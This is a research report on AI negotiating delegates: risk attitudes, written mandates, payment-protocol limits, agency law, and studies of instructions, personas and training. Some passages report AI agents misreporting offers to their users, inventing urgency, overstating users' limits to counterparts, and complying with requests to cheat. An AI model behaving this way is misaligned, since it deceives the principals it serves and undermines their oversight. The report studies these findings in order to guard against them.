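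A test with stated odds can show why a delegate makes a low demand. Suppose a tester tells the seller's delegate that a demand of $1.04 million has a 90 percent chance of success and one of $1.07 million has a 60 percent chance, and the delegate demands $1.04 million. The tester then says that the buyer will certainly accept either price. If the delegate switches to $1.07 million, it was being cautious. If it stays at $1.04 million, it has some other reason, such as a fairness norm or a misunderstanding of its task. A delegate that demands $1.07 million when given the odds but $1.04 million when it has to estimate them is forecasting too pessimistically, so the developer should improve its forecasts and leave α unchanged.

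### Whether choices between gambles predict bargaining

Researchers can measure a model's attitude to risk more directly by offering it gambles. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) looks for certainty equivalents by changing one of two options until the model switches its choice. It then divides the risk premium, the expected value a model would give up to avoid the risk, by the spread of the gamble, so that results can be compared across different stakes. Some of its scenarios put an AI's own resources at stake, such as computing power and access to tools. A principal should look at those results separately, since a model may treat its own resources differently from someone else's money.

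*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimates risk aversion from choices between investments with different returns and risks. Every model tested was risk-averse, though the degree varied by developer. The models' choices were also highly consistent, in that they almost never preferred an investment that was worse on both return and risk, and their rankings almost never contradicted one another. The paper cautions that these preferences may not suit the task a principal delegates.

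Other results suggest that one number describes some models much better than others. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) models their choices using prospect theory, which treats gains and losses differently and allows for distorted probabilities. When the odds were stated, the correlation between the fitted formula and the choices was 1.00 for GPT-5.1 and 0.98 for DeepSeek-R1, but only 0.53 for GPT-4.1. A risk attitude estimated from GPT-4.1's choices would therefore poorly predict even its choices in other gambles.

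*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compares models' behavior across three tasks and separates a model's perception of risk from its response to that risk. In every task, models chose more cautiously when perceived risk was higher. Models differed in how cautious they were at the same level of perceived risk, and the strength of the relationship between perceived risk and caution varied by model and task. For a negotiating delegate, perceived risk would be its own estimate of the chance that the counterpart walks away.

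The evidence that risk-aversion scores predict bargaining is weak. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, the same models looked very cautious when setting reserve prices and almost risk-neutral when deciding how many newspapers to order, although neither task involved haggling. Among the people Dickinson studied, measured risk aversion had no significant effect on how often talks failed. Risk aversion also probably doesn't explain the large differences in Liang and Xu's study, where some companies' models favored buyers and others favored sellers. And a model that avoids risky investments might still escalate when threatened, as models did in simulated crises. Developers can use choices between gambles to screen out erratic models. But to learn what a model will get by default for the person it represents, they have to watch it bargain as both buyer and seller against the counterparts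 it is likely to meet.

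## Turning the principal's wishes into a written mandate

A principal who does not want to rely on a model's default habits has to give it a mandate, a set of written instructions and limits for the negotiation. For the seller of the firm, the hardest part to write is the attitude to risk. The seller can work out a lowest acceptable price from the alternatives, but few people could state their own α.

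### Asking about risk

Researchers measure attitudes to risk with lottery questions, self-reports and records of past behavior. A well-known lottery test by Holt and Laury has ten choices between a safer lottery, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. In both lotteries, the chance of the larger prize rises from 10 percent in the first choice to 100 percent in the last. A risk-neutral person switches to the riskier lottery at the fifth choice, and a cautious person switches later. For a self-report, researchers may simply ask people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10.

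Clatterbuck and colleagues advise developers not to rely on lottery questions about imaginary money. In Holt and Laury's experiments, people were more cautious when they would really receive the winnings, and higher stakes made them more cautious only in that case. Different lottery tests also rank the same people differently. Self-reports have more support. In a survey of 22,000 people in Germany, a simple question about willingness to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of their general attitude. Past behavior is good evidence when the earlier decisions resemble the new one, but someone selling their only firm has no earlier sales to examine. People also misremember what they did, and records often omit the options they turned down.

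Later evidence also favors self-reports over lotteries, but it casts doubt on whether all these methods measure the same thing. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined surveys that used 358 measures of risk attitude and covered 579,114 people. They estimated each type of measure's reliability, meaning the share of the differences between people's scores that is not random error.

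| Type of measure | Example | Reliability | Average correlation with others of its type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated attitude | Willingness to take risks | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported behavior | Drinks in the past week | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Lottery-type tasks | Choices between gambles | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Different types of risk measures had correlations of only about 0.1 or less. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives 0.5 as the usual minimum correlation for concluding that two measures capture the same trait. Random error explained very little of the disagreement, so asking more questions of each type would not eliminate the disagreement.

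Lottery questions predict similar choices made soon afterward better than written instructions do. For *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent. Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, tried to predict 13 further choices by each person. It was right 65 percent of the time with no information about the person, 71 percent with the written instructions and 74 percent with the earlier choices. With just two of the earlier choices, it did as well as with the instructions, as long as those choices were not easy ones.

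The main problem was how people described their preferences. When the model wrote the instructions itself from a person's choices, accuracy rose to 73 percent. Excluding ties, 56 percent of people picked the method that was more accurate for them, which is not clearly better than chance. The whole experiment took about half an hour, so it does not conflict with the low reliability that Bagaïni and colleagues found over longer periods.

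The seller should therefore answer a few difficult questions that use sums like those in the sale. Each should offer a choice between a sure price and a gamble that ends in either a higher price or no sale. The 0-to-10 question can serve as a check. If the answers conflict, the developer can show the seller what the delegate would do under each and let the seller choose. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest sorting users into five broad classes, from extremely cautious to extremely risk-loving, and adjusting the class for each kind of decision. The evidence does not support much more precision.

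### Turning an answer into a rule

Suppose the seller values an even chance of $100,000 or nothing as much as a sure $40,000. With money in thousands of dollars, α must satisfy

1 − e^(−40α) = ½ × (1 − e^(−100α))

A spreadsheet can find the answer by trial and error. It is about 0.0082 per thousand dollars, or 0.0000082 per dollar.

Now the buyer's delegate offers $1.045 million, a sure gain of $45,000. The seller's delegate thinks that holding out has a 60 percent chance of bringing $1.08 million, a gain of $80,000, and a 40 percent chance of ending the talks. Holding out brings $48,000 on average, so a risk-neutral delegate refuses the offer. This seller's delegate accepts it, because the value of holding out is only

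−(1/0.0082) × ln(0.6 × e^(−0.0082 × 80) + 0.4) ≈ 41.5

or about $41,500. The table shows how the decision depends on the seller's original answer.

| Sure amount the seller names | α per $1,000 | Value of holding out | Delegate's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 0.0180 | $34,000 | Accept $45,000 |
| $40,000 | 0.0082 | $41,500 | Accept $45,000 |
| $45,000 | 0.0040 | $44,900 | Accept $45,000 |
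| $48,000 | 0.0016 | $46,800 | Hold out |
| $50,000 | 0 | $48,000 | Hold out |

The decision changes at an answer of about $45,200, so a seller who said $40,000 could be wrong by $5,000 without affecting it. Larger errors cost more when they lead the delegate to hold out than when they lead it to accept. If the seller is really risk-neutral, accepting the offer gives up $3,000 of value. If the seller's true answer is $30,000, holding out loses $11,000 of value.

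Errors in the other figures can matter as much as errors in α. With α at 0.0082, the delegate would hold out if it estimated the chance of success at more than 64 percent rather than 60. If a failed sale cost the seller an extra $7,500 or more, even a risk-neutral delegate would have no reason to hold out. Once the seller has given a rough α, checking the odds and the cost of a breakdown is probably a better use of time than refining α.

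A number is also clearer than an instruction to be careful. Of the two final demands compared earlier, the higher is worth $37,100 to this seller and the lower $35,400, so the seller's delegate should make the higher one. A delegate told only to play it safe might well make the lower one.

However, a model may not apply the number accurately. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) found that prompts changed models' attitudes to risk in a general way but not by a precise amount. It is safer to have the delegate estimate the odds and let a separate program calculate what holding out is worth. If a breakdown costs an extra c, the program uses

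value = −(1/α) × ln(p × e^(−αg) + (1 − p) × e^(αc))

where p is the chance of success and g is the gain from the better deal.

Some people's choices don't fit any value of α. They prefer a sure prize to an 80 percent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 percent chance of the larger prize to a 25 percent chance of the smaller. Expected utility theory rules out this pair of choices, because the second choice only divides both probabilities by four. About three quarters of Ellis and Huang's participants made this or a related reversal at least once, and their written instructions tended to be less accurate. The developer can check for this pattern by including one question in which neither option is certain. If the seller cares especially about certainty, the mandate can tell the delegate to consult the seller before risking a sure offer.

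### A model mandate

The mandate below is for the sale of the firm. The last column lists who or what, other than the delegate, checks each entry.

| Entry | Instruction to the delegate | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation value | Sell for no less than $1.0 million. | Software compares the price |
| Cost of breakdown | Count a failed sale as a gain of zero. The seller will send new figures if a lender refuses to extend the firm's loan. | Calculation program |
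| Risk coefficient | Use α = 0.0082 per $1,000 of gain to compare a sure offer with holding out. | Calculation program |
| Maximum loss | Agree to no refunds or warranties that could cost the seller more than $20,000 in total. | Software checks the cap, and a lawyer reads the terms |
| Fairness floor | Aim for equal gains. If a final offer is below $1.02 million, ask the seller before accepting or refusing it. | Software holds the offer |
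| Commitments | Do not bind yourself to any price above $1.0 million. Make no threats. | Seller reviews the transcript |
| Disclosure | Share the firm's accounts. Keep the reservation value, α and the loan date private. Never invent a rival bid or make any other false statement. | Seller reviews the transcript |
| Asking the seller | Allow 24 hours for an answer. If none comes, let the offer lapse if it is below $1.02 million and otherwise follow the risk rule. | Software sends the alert |
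| Authority | Tell the buyer at the start that only the seller can sign. This mandate expires on June 30. | Software rejects later deals |

The seller has to update related entries together. If the lender refuses to extend the loan and a failed sale would then cost $60,000 more, the seller must also lower the reservation value to $940,000.

Under the fairness entry, the delegate refers low offers to the seller, because a one-time seller gains no reputation by refusing them. The best instruction for when the seller doesn't answer depends on how long the seller can wait. A seller who can find another buyer next month may prefer to let a $1.01 million offer lapse, but one who will run out of cash on Friday should tell the delegate to accept it.

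*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) covered 45 everyday and work situations and found that people often wanted an AI agent to do much of a task while they kept oversight, approval or the final decision. They also distinguished how much work the agent did from how much authority it had. The model mandate makes the same distinction by letting the delegate conduct all of the talks but not sign anything.

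A developer who gives the delegate the seller's past choices as well as written instructions should specify which takes priority. Ellis and Huang found that when the two conflicted, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent of the time.

### Limits that software should enforce

A delegate can misread its instructions, and the other party can try to talk it out of them. If a limit is written as a number, ordinary software can check the agreed terms against it before the deal becomes final.

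Shopping agents already have a standard for such checks. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, and donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards (PPC Land, *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*, 2026). Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who is present sees the final purchase and signs it. A user who will be absent signs an "open" mandate with limits, and the agent later signs a "closed" one for a particular purchase. Software then checks that the purchase fits the limits. The protocol treats the agent as a possible attacker, so a language model may not perform these checks or control the screen on which the user signs.

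AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a user can set, including a range for each payment, a total budget and a list of approved payees. The total budget matters when an agent makes many deals, because a thousand contracts of $10,000 each add up to $10 million even if every one is within the limit for a single payment. AP2 also recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. An agent may not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, which stops it from using one authorization for several purchases.

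AP2 covers purchases and does not govern haggling, but developers can add new kinds of limits, such as a minimum sale price. The seller's bank or lawyer should check that minimum, so that the buyer never sees it. Similarly, in AP2 the merchant verifies the purchase, the provider of the card or account verifies the payment limits, and the agent shows each of them only the limits it needs for its check.

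Signed mandates and receipts also provide evidence if the parties later disagree. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, writes that people investigating fraud or resolving disputes need to establish what the user authorized, what the agent was allowed to do and whether the transaction stayed within those limits. Such records can show that a price of $1.01 million was within the seller's mandate, but not whether the delegate should have obtained $1.05 million, because that depends on how well it judged the buyer.

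### When an agent's deal binds the principal

Minnesota Statutes' *325L.14 Automated Transactions* allows the electronic agents of two parties to commit their principals to a contract even if nobody knew what the agents did or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. The section is Minnesota's version of a rule in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that most US states have adopted. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI agents can probably bind their users in this way.

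The harder cases concern how much the user authorized. FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent When the Agent Clicks Who Assents* frames the issue as when a principal's earlier delegation and the agent's later actions together amount to legally sufficient assent. For example, a seller might ask an agent to "find a buyer," and the agent might accept an offer. The seller may have wanted only a list of names, while the buyer reasonably believed the firm was sold.

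A private limit may not protect the seller in such a case. Under ordinary agency law, a deal can bind a principal whose own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had authority, even if the agent had secret instructions not to make it. Courts have not settled how this applies to AI delegates, and other countries have their own rules. The model mandate reduces the risk by having the delegate tell the buyer at the start that only the seller can sign. A company with thousands of small contracts would lose much of the benefit of automation if a person had to sign each one. It could instead announce that its delegate may commit the company to at most $10,000 per contract. This cap need not reveal what the company would pay for any particular item.

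### How the form of an instruction changes what people ask for

The way a developer asks for instructions can affect how honest those instructions are. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. Some people reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program to do it.

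| How people gave instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

The results were nearly the same in two experiments, one with 597 people and the other with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues suggest that examples and dials make cheating easier because people don't have to spell out what they want the machine to do. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have looked dishonest six times in seven. That could exaggerate the effect, but the main findings also held when the researchers measured how much people inflated the rolls.

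When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for cheating, about the same share as when they wrote rules. They asked for about as much cheating from human agents as from machines, but language models carried out nearly all requests for full cheating, while human agents often refused, even though refusing cost them money. In a second task, which involved reporting income for tax, the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, complied with about 60 percent of requests for full cheating. The most effective safeguard was a specific prohibition at the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about honesty were less effective.

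People may also choose a dishonest delegate instead of asking for dishonesty. In another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, principals who could see agents' past reports preferred the dishonest agents. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite a similar finding by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, in which principals tended to pick the agents who would give the least to others. A marketplace that ranks negotiating delegates only by the prices they obtain could therefore encourage sellers to choose delegates that lie.

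A slider from "fair" to "highest price" would let the seller benefit from an invented rival bid without requesting one. A form should ask whether the delegate may mention other bidders, and allow it to do so only if they exist. Die rolls differ from bargaining, where people generally accept that a negotiator will hide a reservation value. But the results suggest using different methods for different entries in the mandate. Examples convey an attitude to risk well, as Ellis and Huang found, while explicit rules are better for honesty because they force the principal to decide what to permit.

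### When several principals disagree

The members of a partnership, board or government department may have different attitudes to risk. Suppose three partners each own a third of a firm that faces the same choice as before. Each partner would get either a sure $15,000 or a 60 percent chance of about $26,700.

| Partner | α per $1,000 | Value of holding out | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boldest | 0.002 | $15,800 | Hold out |
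| Middle | 0.0082 | $15,300 | Hold out |
| Most cautious | 0.03 | $13,400 | Accept |

The middle partner has the same α as the single seller but prefers to hold out, because each partner has only a third of the gain at stake. A delegate that applied an α of 0.0082 to the whole gain would be three times too cautious for this partner. The mandate must therefore specify whether α applies to one person's share or to the total.

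A majority would hold out. This would cost the most cautious partner $1,600 of value and bring the other two only $1,100 between them. The partners can do better by sharing the risk unequally. The boldest partner could promise the most cautious one $15,000 whatever happens, in exchange for that partner's share of the proceeds. Holding out is then worth about $16,300 to the boldest partner, and nobody is worse off than if they had all accepted the offer.

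The economist Robert Wilson showed in 1968 that a group whose members have CARA utility and share risk efficiently should act like one person whose risk tolerance, 1/α, is the sum of theirs. The three partners' tolerances add up to about $655,000, which gives an α of about 0.0015 per thousand dollars. With that α, holding out is worth $46,800 to the group, so the delegate should refuse the $45,000.

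If the partners cannot make such side payments, they need a rule for choosing α. If they use the average of their figures, 0.0134, the delegate accepts the offer, but if they use the median, 0.0082, it holds out. A cautious partner could also raise the average by exaggerating and claiming an α of 0.1, which would leave the median unchanged. Neither rule is fair if one partner has much more to lose, for example because their home secures the firm's loan. That partner could reasonably ask for a veto over risking a sure offer.

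In a large organization, the person who fills in the form may not bear the result. A purchasing manager who would be blamed for one failed contract may enter a much higher α than suits a company with thousands of contracts. The company should therefore set α centrally and let the manager supply the facts about each deal.

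## Whether instructions change how the delegate bargains

A mandate helps the seller of the firm only if the delegate bargains differently because of it. Software can enforce a minimum price, but it can't make a delegate as cautious or tough as the seller wants. Developers try to produce those traits with written instructions, personality settings, risk personas and further training. Each can change what a model does, though not always as the developer intended.

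### Two experiments with nearly opposite results

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for AI agents that would negotiate over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy one from a dealer for $22,000, so the surplus was $4,000. Everyone wrote instructions for both roles and earned a bonus that rose with the surplus their agents won. They could simulate the negotiation as often as they liked before submitting.

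All the writers had the same paid goal and the agents knew nothing about them, yet the writers' personal characteristics explained about 17 percent of the variation in outcomes. The text of the instructions, converted into numbers that represent its meaning, explained 63 percent. That figure may be too high, because with so many numbers, some will match the results by chance. Better models made little difference. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) also reports that outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated directly, and that the writers' gender and personality predicted results, sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between people.

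Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found that an agent's model mattered, but found no clear effect from the negotiating style the participant requested. In the experiment, 69 employees each had $100 to spend and let Claude agents trade their belongings. Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes, and the answers shaped their agent's instructions. The agents then made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting anyone. Anthropic also ran three copies of the market for comparison. In two of the four markets, each agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest.

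The ranges in this table follow from the p-values that Anthropic reports.

| Comparison | Estimated effect | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive instructions, chance of selling an item | +5.2 points | −8 to +18 points |
| Aggressive instructions, price paid as a buyer | +$0.56 | −$3.30 to +$4.50 |
| Opus instead of Haiku, price received as a seller | +$2.68 | +$0.30 to +$5.10 |
| Opus instead of Haiku, price paid as a buyer | −$2.45 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |

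Half of all items sold for $12 or less, so a difference of $2 or $3 was large. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Sellers who had asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the difference shrank to about $1 and could easily have been due to chance.

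The participants did not notice which model had represented them. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could be chance. People's satisfaction with their deals is therefore poor evidence that their delegate bargained well.

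### Why the results may differ

Anthropic acknowledges the tension with the study by Imas and colleagues, but the experiments measured different things. Imas and colleagues looked at the full instructions, which could include an opening price, the size of each concession and when to walk away. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and judge only whether a participant had asked for aggressive bargaining. One participant told the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first," which didn't specify how low the first offer should be.

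In Project Deal, the same model interviewed every participant, which may also have evened out differences in skill. People in the car experiment had to write a full strategy themselves, and they could rehearse it and fix what failed. The car experiment's $4,000 surplus also left more room for strategy to matter than a $12 item sold to a coworker in Project Deal.

Project Deal was also too small to rule out an effect of style. The range for aggressive buyers includes a saving of $2.45, as much as Opus saved its buyers. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but participants chose their own style, so the aggressive ones may have brought different goods. Adjusting for asking prices may also have removed part of the effect, since asking for more is one way to bargain hard. The experiment is good evidence that the strength of the model matters, but only weak evidence that instructions don't.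 Its result on models may conflict less with the car experiment than it seems, because Anthropic compared its strongest model with its smallest, and two capable models could get much more similar results.

For the sale of the firm, it is safer to assume that the delegate will respond more to specific numbers and moves, such as "Open at $1.09 million and come down by at most $10,000 at a time", than to a general instruction like "bargain hard", which gives it little to follow. Neither experiment tested this directly.

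### Warmth and dominance

Developers can also give a delegate a personality. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents held 180,098 negotiations over furniture prices, a rental contract and a job offer. GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning firmness and advocacy for one's own interests.

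Warm agents reached deals more often than colder agents. In the contract talks, they earned fewer points per deal but more points overall, because fewer of their talks failed. Dominant agents won more from each deal and got better prices on average, but their talks ran longer and failed more often.

Like a cautious delegate, the warm agents closed more deals but on worse terms. A developer who asks for warmth only to make a delegate pleasant may therefore also get a softer bargainer. The competition's results showed no significant interaction between warmth and firmness, so they give no reason to think that warmth cancels the benefits of firmness. A developer could ask for a friendly tone and specify separately what the delegate may concede.

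These results are correlations. Nobody assigned the prompts at random, and people who write good instructions may also tend to write warm ones.

In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) assigned personas to the models and found that cooperative and altruistic sellers did worse than those given no persona. They ran 1,737 negotiations between models that are now old. The item cost the seller 40 to make, and the buyer was willing to pay up to 60. Competitive and cunning sellers got a price above 50 in about 65 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent for sellers with no persona and about 15 percent for cooperative and altruistic ones.

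Part of the conflict with the competition arises because Jeon and colleagues scored a failed negotiation as a draw, so a tough seller risked little by refusing. Their altruistic seller was also willing to sacrifice its own gains, whereas a warm agent can be friendly and still want a good price. The cunning persona could mislead the other side, so its success is of little use to a principal whose mandate forbids false statements.

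*Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) proposes setting an agent's warmth and dominance as numbers, such as 50 out of 100 for each. The article notes that raising warmth from 60 to 70 may change behavior by a different amount than raising it from 70 to 80, and that the effect may vary with the negotiation and the underlying model. It adds that warm behavior in a model does not necessarily reflect a stable disposition, as it would in a person. Vaccaro and Curhan therefore call for researchers to repeat such experiments across models and prompts.

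A warmth setting of 70 doesn't correspond to a fixed price or risk of failure. To use such a setting in the sale, a developer would have to run the delegate at several levels, record what it demanded and how often talks failed, and repeat the tests whenever the model changed.

### Cautious and bold personas

A persona can also describe an attitude to risk directly. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave such personas to copies of Llama-3.3-70B, an older model. In each round, an agent chose one of nine locations. Higher-numbered locations offered larger rewards but a greater chance of a predator attack, which brought a fixed loss. The agents had to learn the odds from experience, and the researchers compared them with 764 people who had done the same task.

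| Player | Average location when alone | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious persona | 3.1 | 15% |
| Neutral persona | 4.5 | 27% |
| Bold persona | 7.2 | 58% |
| No persona | 4.3 | 24% |
| People | 4.9 | 33% |

The personas had the intended effect when agents played alone. Okada and colleagues then put the agents in pairs, where each member chose a location and the pair went to the midpoint. Both agents moved toward each other, but the more cautious one moved about 0.67 steps and the bolder one only 0.36. Among people, the bolder partner moved more, by 0.54 steps compared with 0.34. When a cautious persona was paired with a bold one, their choices averaged 5.7, compared with an average of 5.1 when such agents chose alone.

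Some of this may have been learning rather than giving in. Working alone, cautious agents earned about half as much as bold ones, and agents were more likely to compromise when it raised their rewards. But while people tended to move closer when their partner had just done so, the agents showed no detectable response of this kind. A delegate like this could make concessions whether or not its partner made any in return.

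In this task, giving way meant accepting more risk rather than a lower price. The nearest equivalent in the sale would be a seller's delegate that dislikes refund clauses but agrees to one because the buyer's delegate is comfortable with it. Capping refunds in the mandate would prevent the worst outcomes, whatever the delegate's persona. The experiment is only a warning, though, because it involved one model, with no haggling and no option to walk away.

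Other research suggests that risk personas are less dependable than the solo results imply. Liu, Tang and colleagues found in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* that models made reasonable choices for different personas in simple settings but did worse in complex ones. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 models in *AI as Decision-Maker* and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. A 10 percent higher score on ethics reduced a model's appetite for risk by 2 to 8 percent, and the added caution persisted despite prompts. A nearly risk-neutral company's delegate may therefore stay more cautious than instructed.

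### When the principal stays in touch

Most experiments give an agent its instructions and then leave it alone, but a real seller might check in, answer questions and approve the final price. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this contact in 11,200 runs, with eight models and seven bargaining games. In some runs, neither agent had a user to consult, and each agent's prompt fully described its user's preferences. In others, one agent had to learn those preferences from a user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, who also had to approve the deal.

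Pan and colleagues varied how much the user took part:

| User's involvement | Change in payout | Runs with misconduct toward the user | Runs with misconduct toward the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user | – | Not possible | 2.6% |
| Only neutral replies, such as "I'll leave it to you" | −0.3% | 8.6% | About 4% |
| A real consultation at the start, then neutral replies | +7.0% | 8.8% | About 4% |
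| Full participation | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

Agents with a fully involved user made more offers, 5.0 on average compared with 2.9, and conceded less each time. Their payouts rose most in simple contests over money, by 36 percent in a buyer-seller game and 26 percent when dividing $100. They did not rise significantly in two games about dividing several kinds of goods, where players gain partly by finding good trades. Two principals who both stayed in touch shouldn't each expect 13.7 percent more, because only one side had a user in these games, and when two sides divide a fixed sum, tougher bargaining helps one only at the other's expense.

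Contact also made agents less honest. Misconduct toward counterparts included misstating earlier offers and inventing urgency, and longer conversations explained only about a third of its increase. Misconduct toward users was mostly misreporting, such as telling the user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. The rate of misconduct toward users ranged from 1.6 percent of runs for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither kind of misconduct was measurably linked to higher payouts, so a principal appears to gain nothing by tolerating it.

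Agents with a user also presented flexible wishes as fixed limits more often, in 17.4 percent of runs compared with 2.9 percent. In one run, the user called a figure a strong target, not a minimum, but the agent told the other side it was non-negotiable. If the seller in the sale hopes for $1.05 million and the delegate announces this as the lowest possible price, a buyer who would pay at most $1.04 million may leave, even though the seller would gladly have accepted that. Software that checks the final price would not catch the mistake, because there would be no sale.

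The users in this experiment were simulated and had clear preferences, and another language model judged the agents' conduct, so the exact rates may not carry over to people. The results still support having a thorough conversation before the talks begin, because that conversation produced about half of the gain in payouts. When the delegate later asks for approval, the seller should see the buyer's actual messages and not just the delegate's summary.

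### Adviser, coach or delegate

A principal who wants more control could still do the negotiating and use the AI for help. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of using an AI with 243 people, who played the chip-trading game that Qian and colleagues had used to compare people with models. In one game, an adviser suggested each move and the player could change it. In another, a coach commented on a move the player had drafted. In the third, a delegate moved for the player, who could not change or veto its moves. All three ran on the same version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could ignore the AI on any turn.

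| Type of help | Players who preferred it | Change in the group's share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 points |

The remaining 21 percent wanted no AI at all. Earlier groups without AI had achieved about 54 percent of the possible gain. The improvement with the delegate is promising but uncertain. If the delegate had no effect, an improvement this large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time, or about 10 percent after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons.

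Zhu and colleagues think that players filtered out some of the AI's benefit. Trades that the AI helped propose created more joint gain than trades that people proposed alone, but players often edited or ignored suggestions from the adviser and the coach, returning to the cautious, even swaps that people made without AI. Trades that players proposed themselves were better in the delegate games than in the others, which may mean that the delegates' offers improved the market for everyone.

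Time pressure probably exaggerated the delegate's advantage. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal, and the AI took more than ten seconds of that to respond, whereas someone selling a firm has days to consider an adviser's suggestion.

The experiment also scored people only on money. If a player edits a risky offer because they dislike the risk, the filter is working as intended, even though the expected gain falls. But if they edit it out of habit, they lose money without getting anything in return. A seller who has thought carefully about α has less reason to second-guess every offer.

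### Training a model to be cautious

Training alters the model itself, so its effects don't disappear when someone changes the prompt, as instructions do. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* found that further training changed a model's attitude to risk more effectively than prompts or examples did. But nobody can safely or cheaply train a delegate on real decisions with enormous stakes, so a developer has to train it on small ones and hope that the caution carries over.

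Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, measured how far trained risk aversion generalizes. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, using constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) as the target. After training, they offered it choices between a likely modest payment and a less likely but astronomically large prize, up to 98 orders of magnitude beyond the training range. The untrained model chose the safer option about 2 percent of the time.

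| Method | How it works | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model learns from worked examples of cautious answers | 70% |
| Tie training | The same, but some examples have two or more equally good options | 70% |
| Direct preference optimization | The model learns to prefer a cautious answer over a risk-neutral one | 52% |
| Activation steering | Developers adjust the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |

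The best methods made the model take the gamble far less often, but it still did so about three times in ten. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in other small models and concluded that the trained caution is not yet consistent enough to rely on as a safeguard.

The sale of the firm is a milder test, because a $100,000 surplus is only a thousand times a $100 prize. But a failure rate near 30 percent would be unacceptable in talks where one reckless demand could bankrupt a company or start a conflict. Cautious behavior in a thousand small purchases doesn't justify letting a delegate take such a risk alone. For high-stakes talks, developers should treat trained caution only as a backup to the mandate's calculation program and a person's approval.

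How developers describe the trait also affects how well it carries over. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave as though they could always see the description. The training used 960 open-ended situations, none in the format of the later tests. Statements such as "I am risk-averse" worked better on all four models than rules about what to do in a given situation. Adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

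Success depended heavily on the model. All four acted cautiously when the description was in the prompt. After training without it, the two Gemma models were nearly as cautious, but the two Qwen models fell well short. The ranking shifted when Dhoot and colleagues changed the form of the questions. The best Qwen versions chose correctly 90 and 95 percent of the time on average, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained on examples in the original format. With Gemma, the models trained on examples did at least as well. One Gemma model also became so cautious that it turned down every favorable gamble in a test of whether it had learned the right degree of caution.

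As a side effect, training made all four models more inclined to favor short-term rewards. Impatience weakens a negotiator when each rejected offer delays the deal, so a delegate trained to be careful might also settle too soon. Dhoot and colleagues tested choices rather than negotiations, so whether this would happen is unknown.

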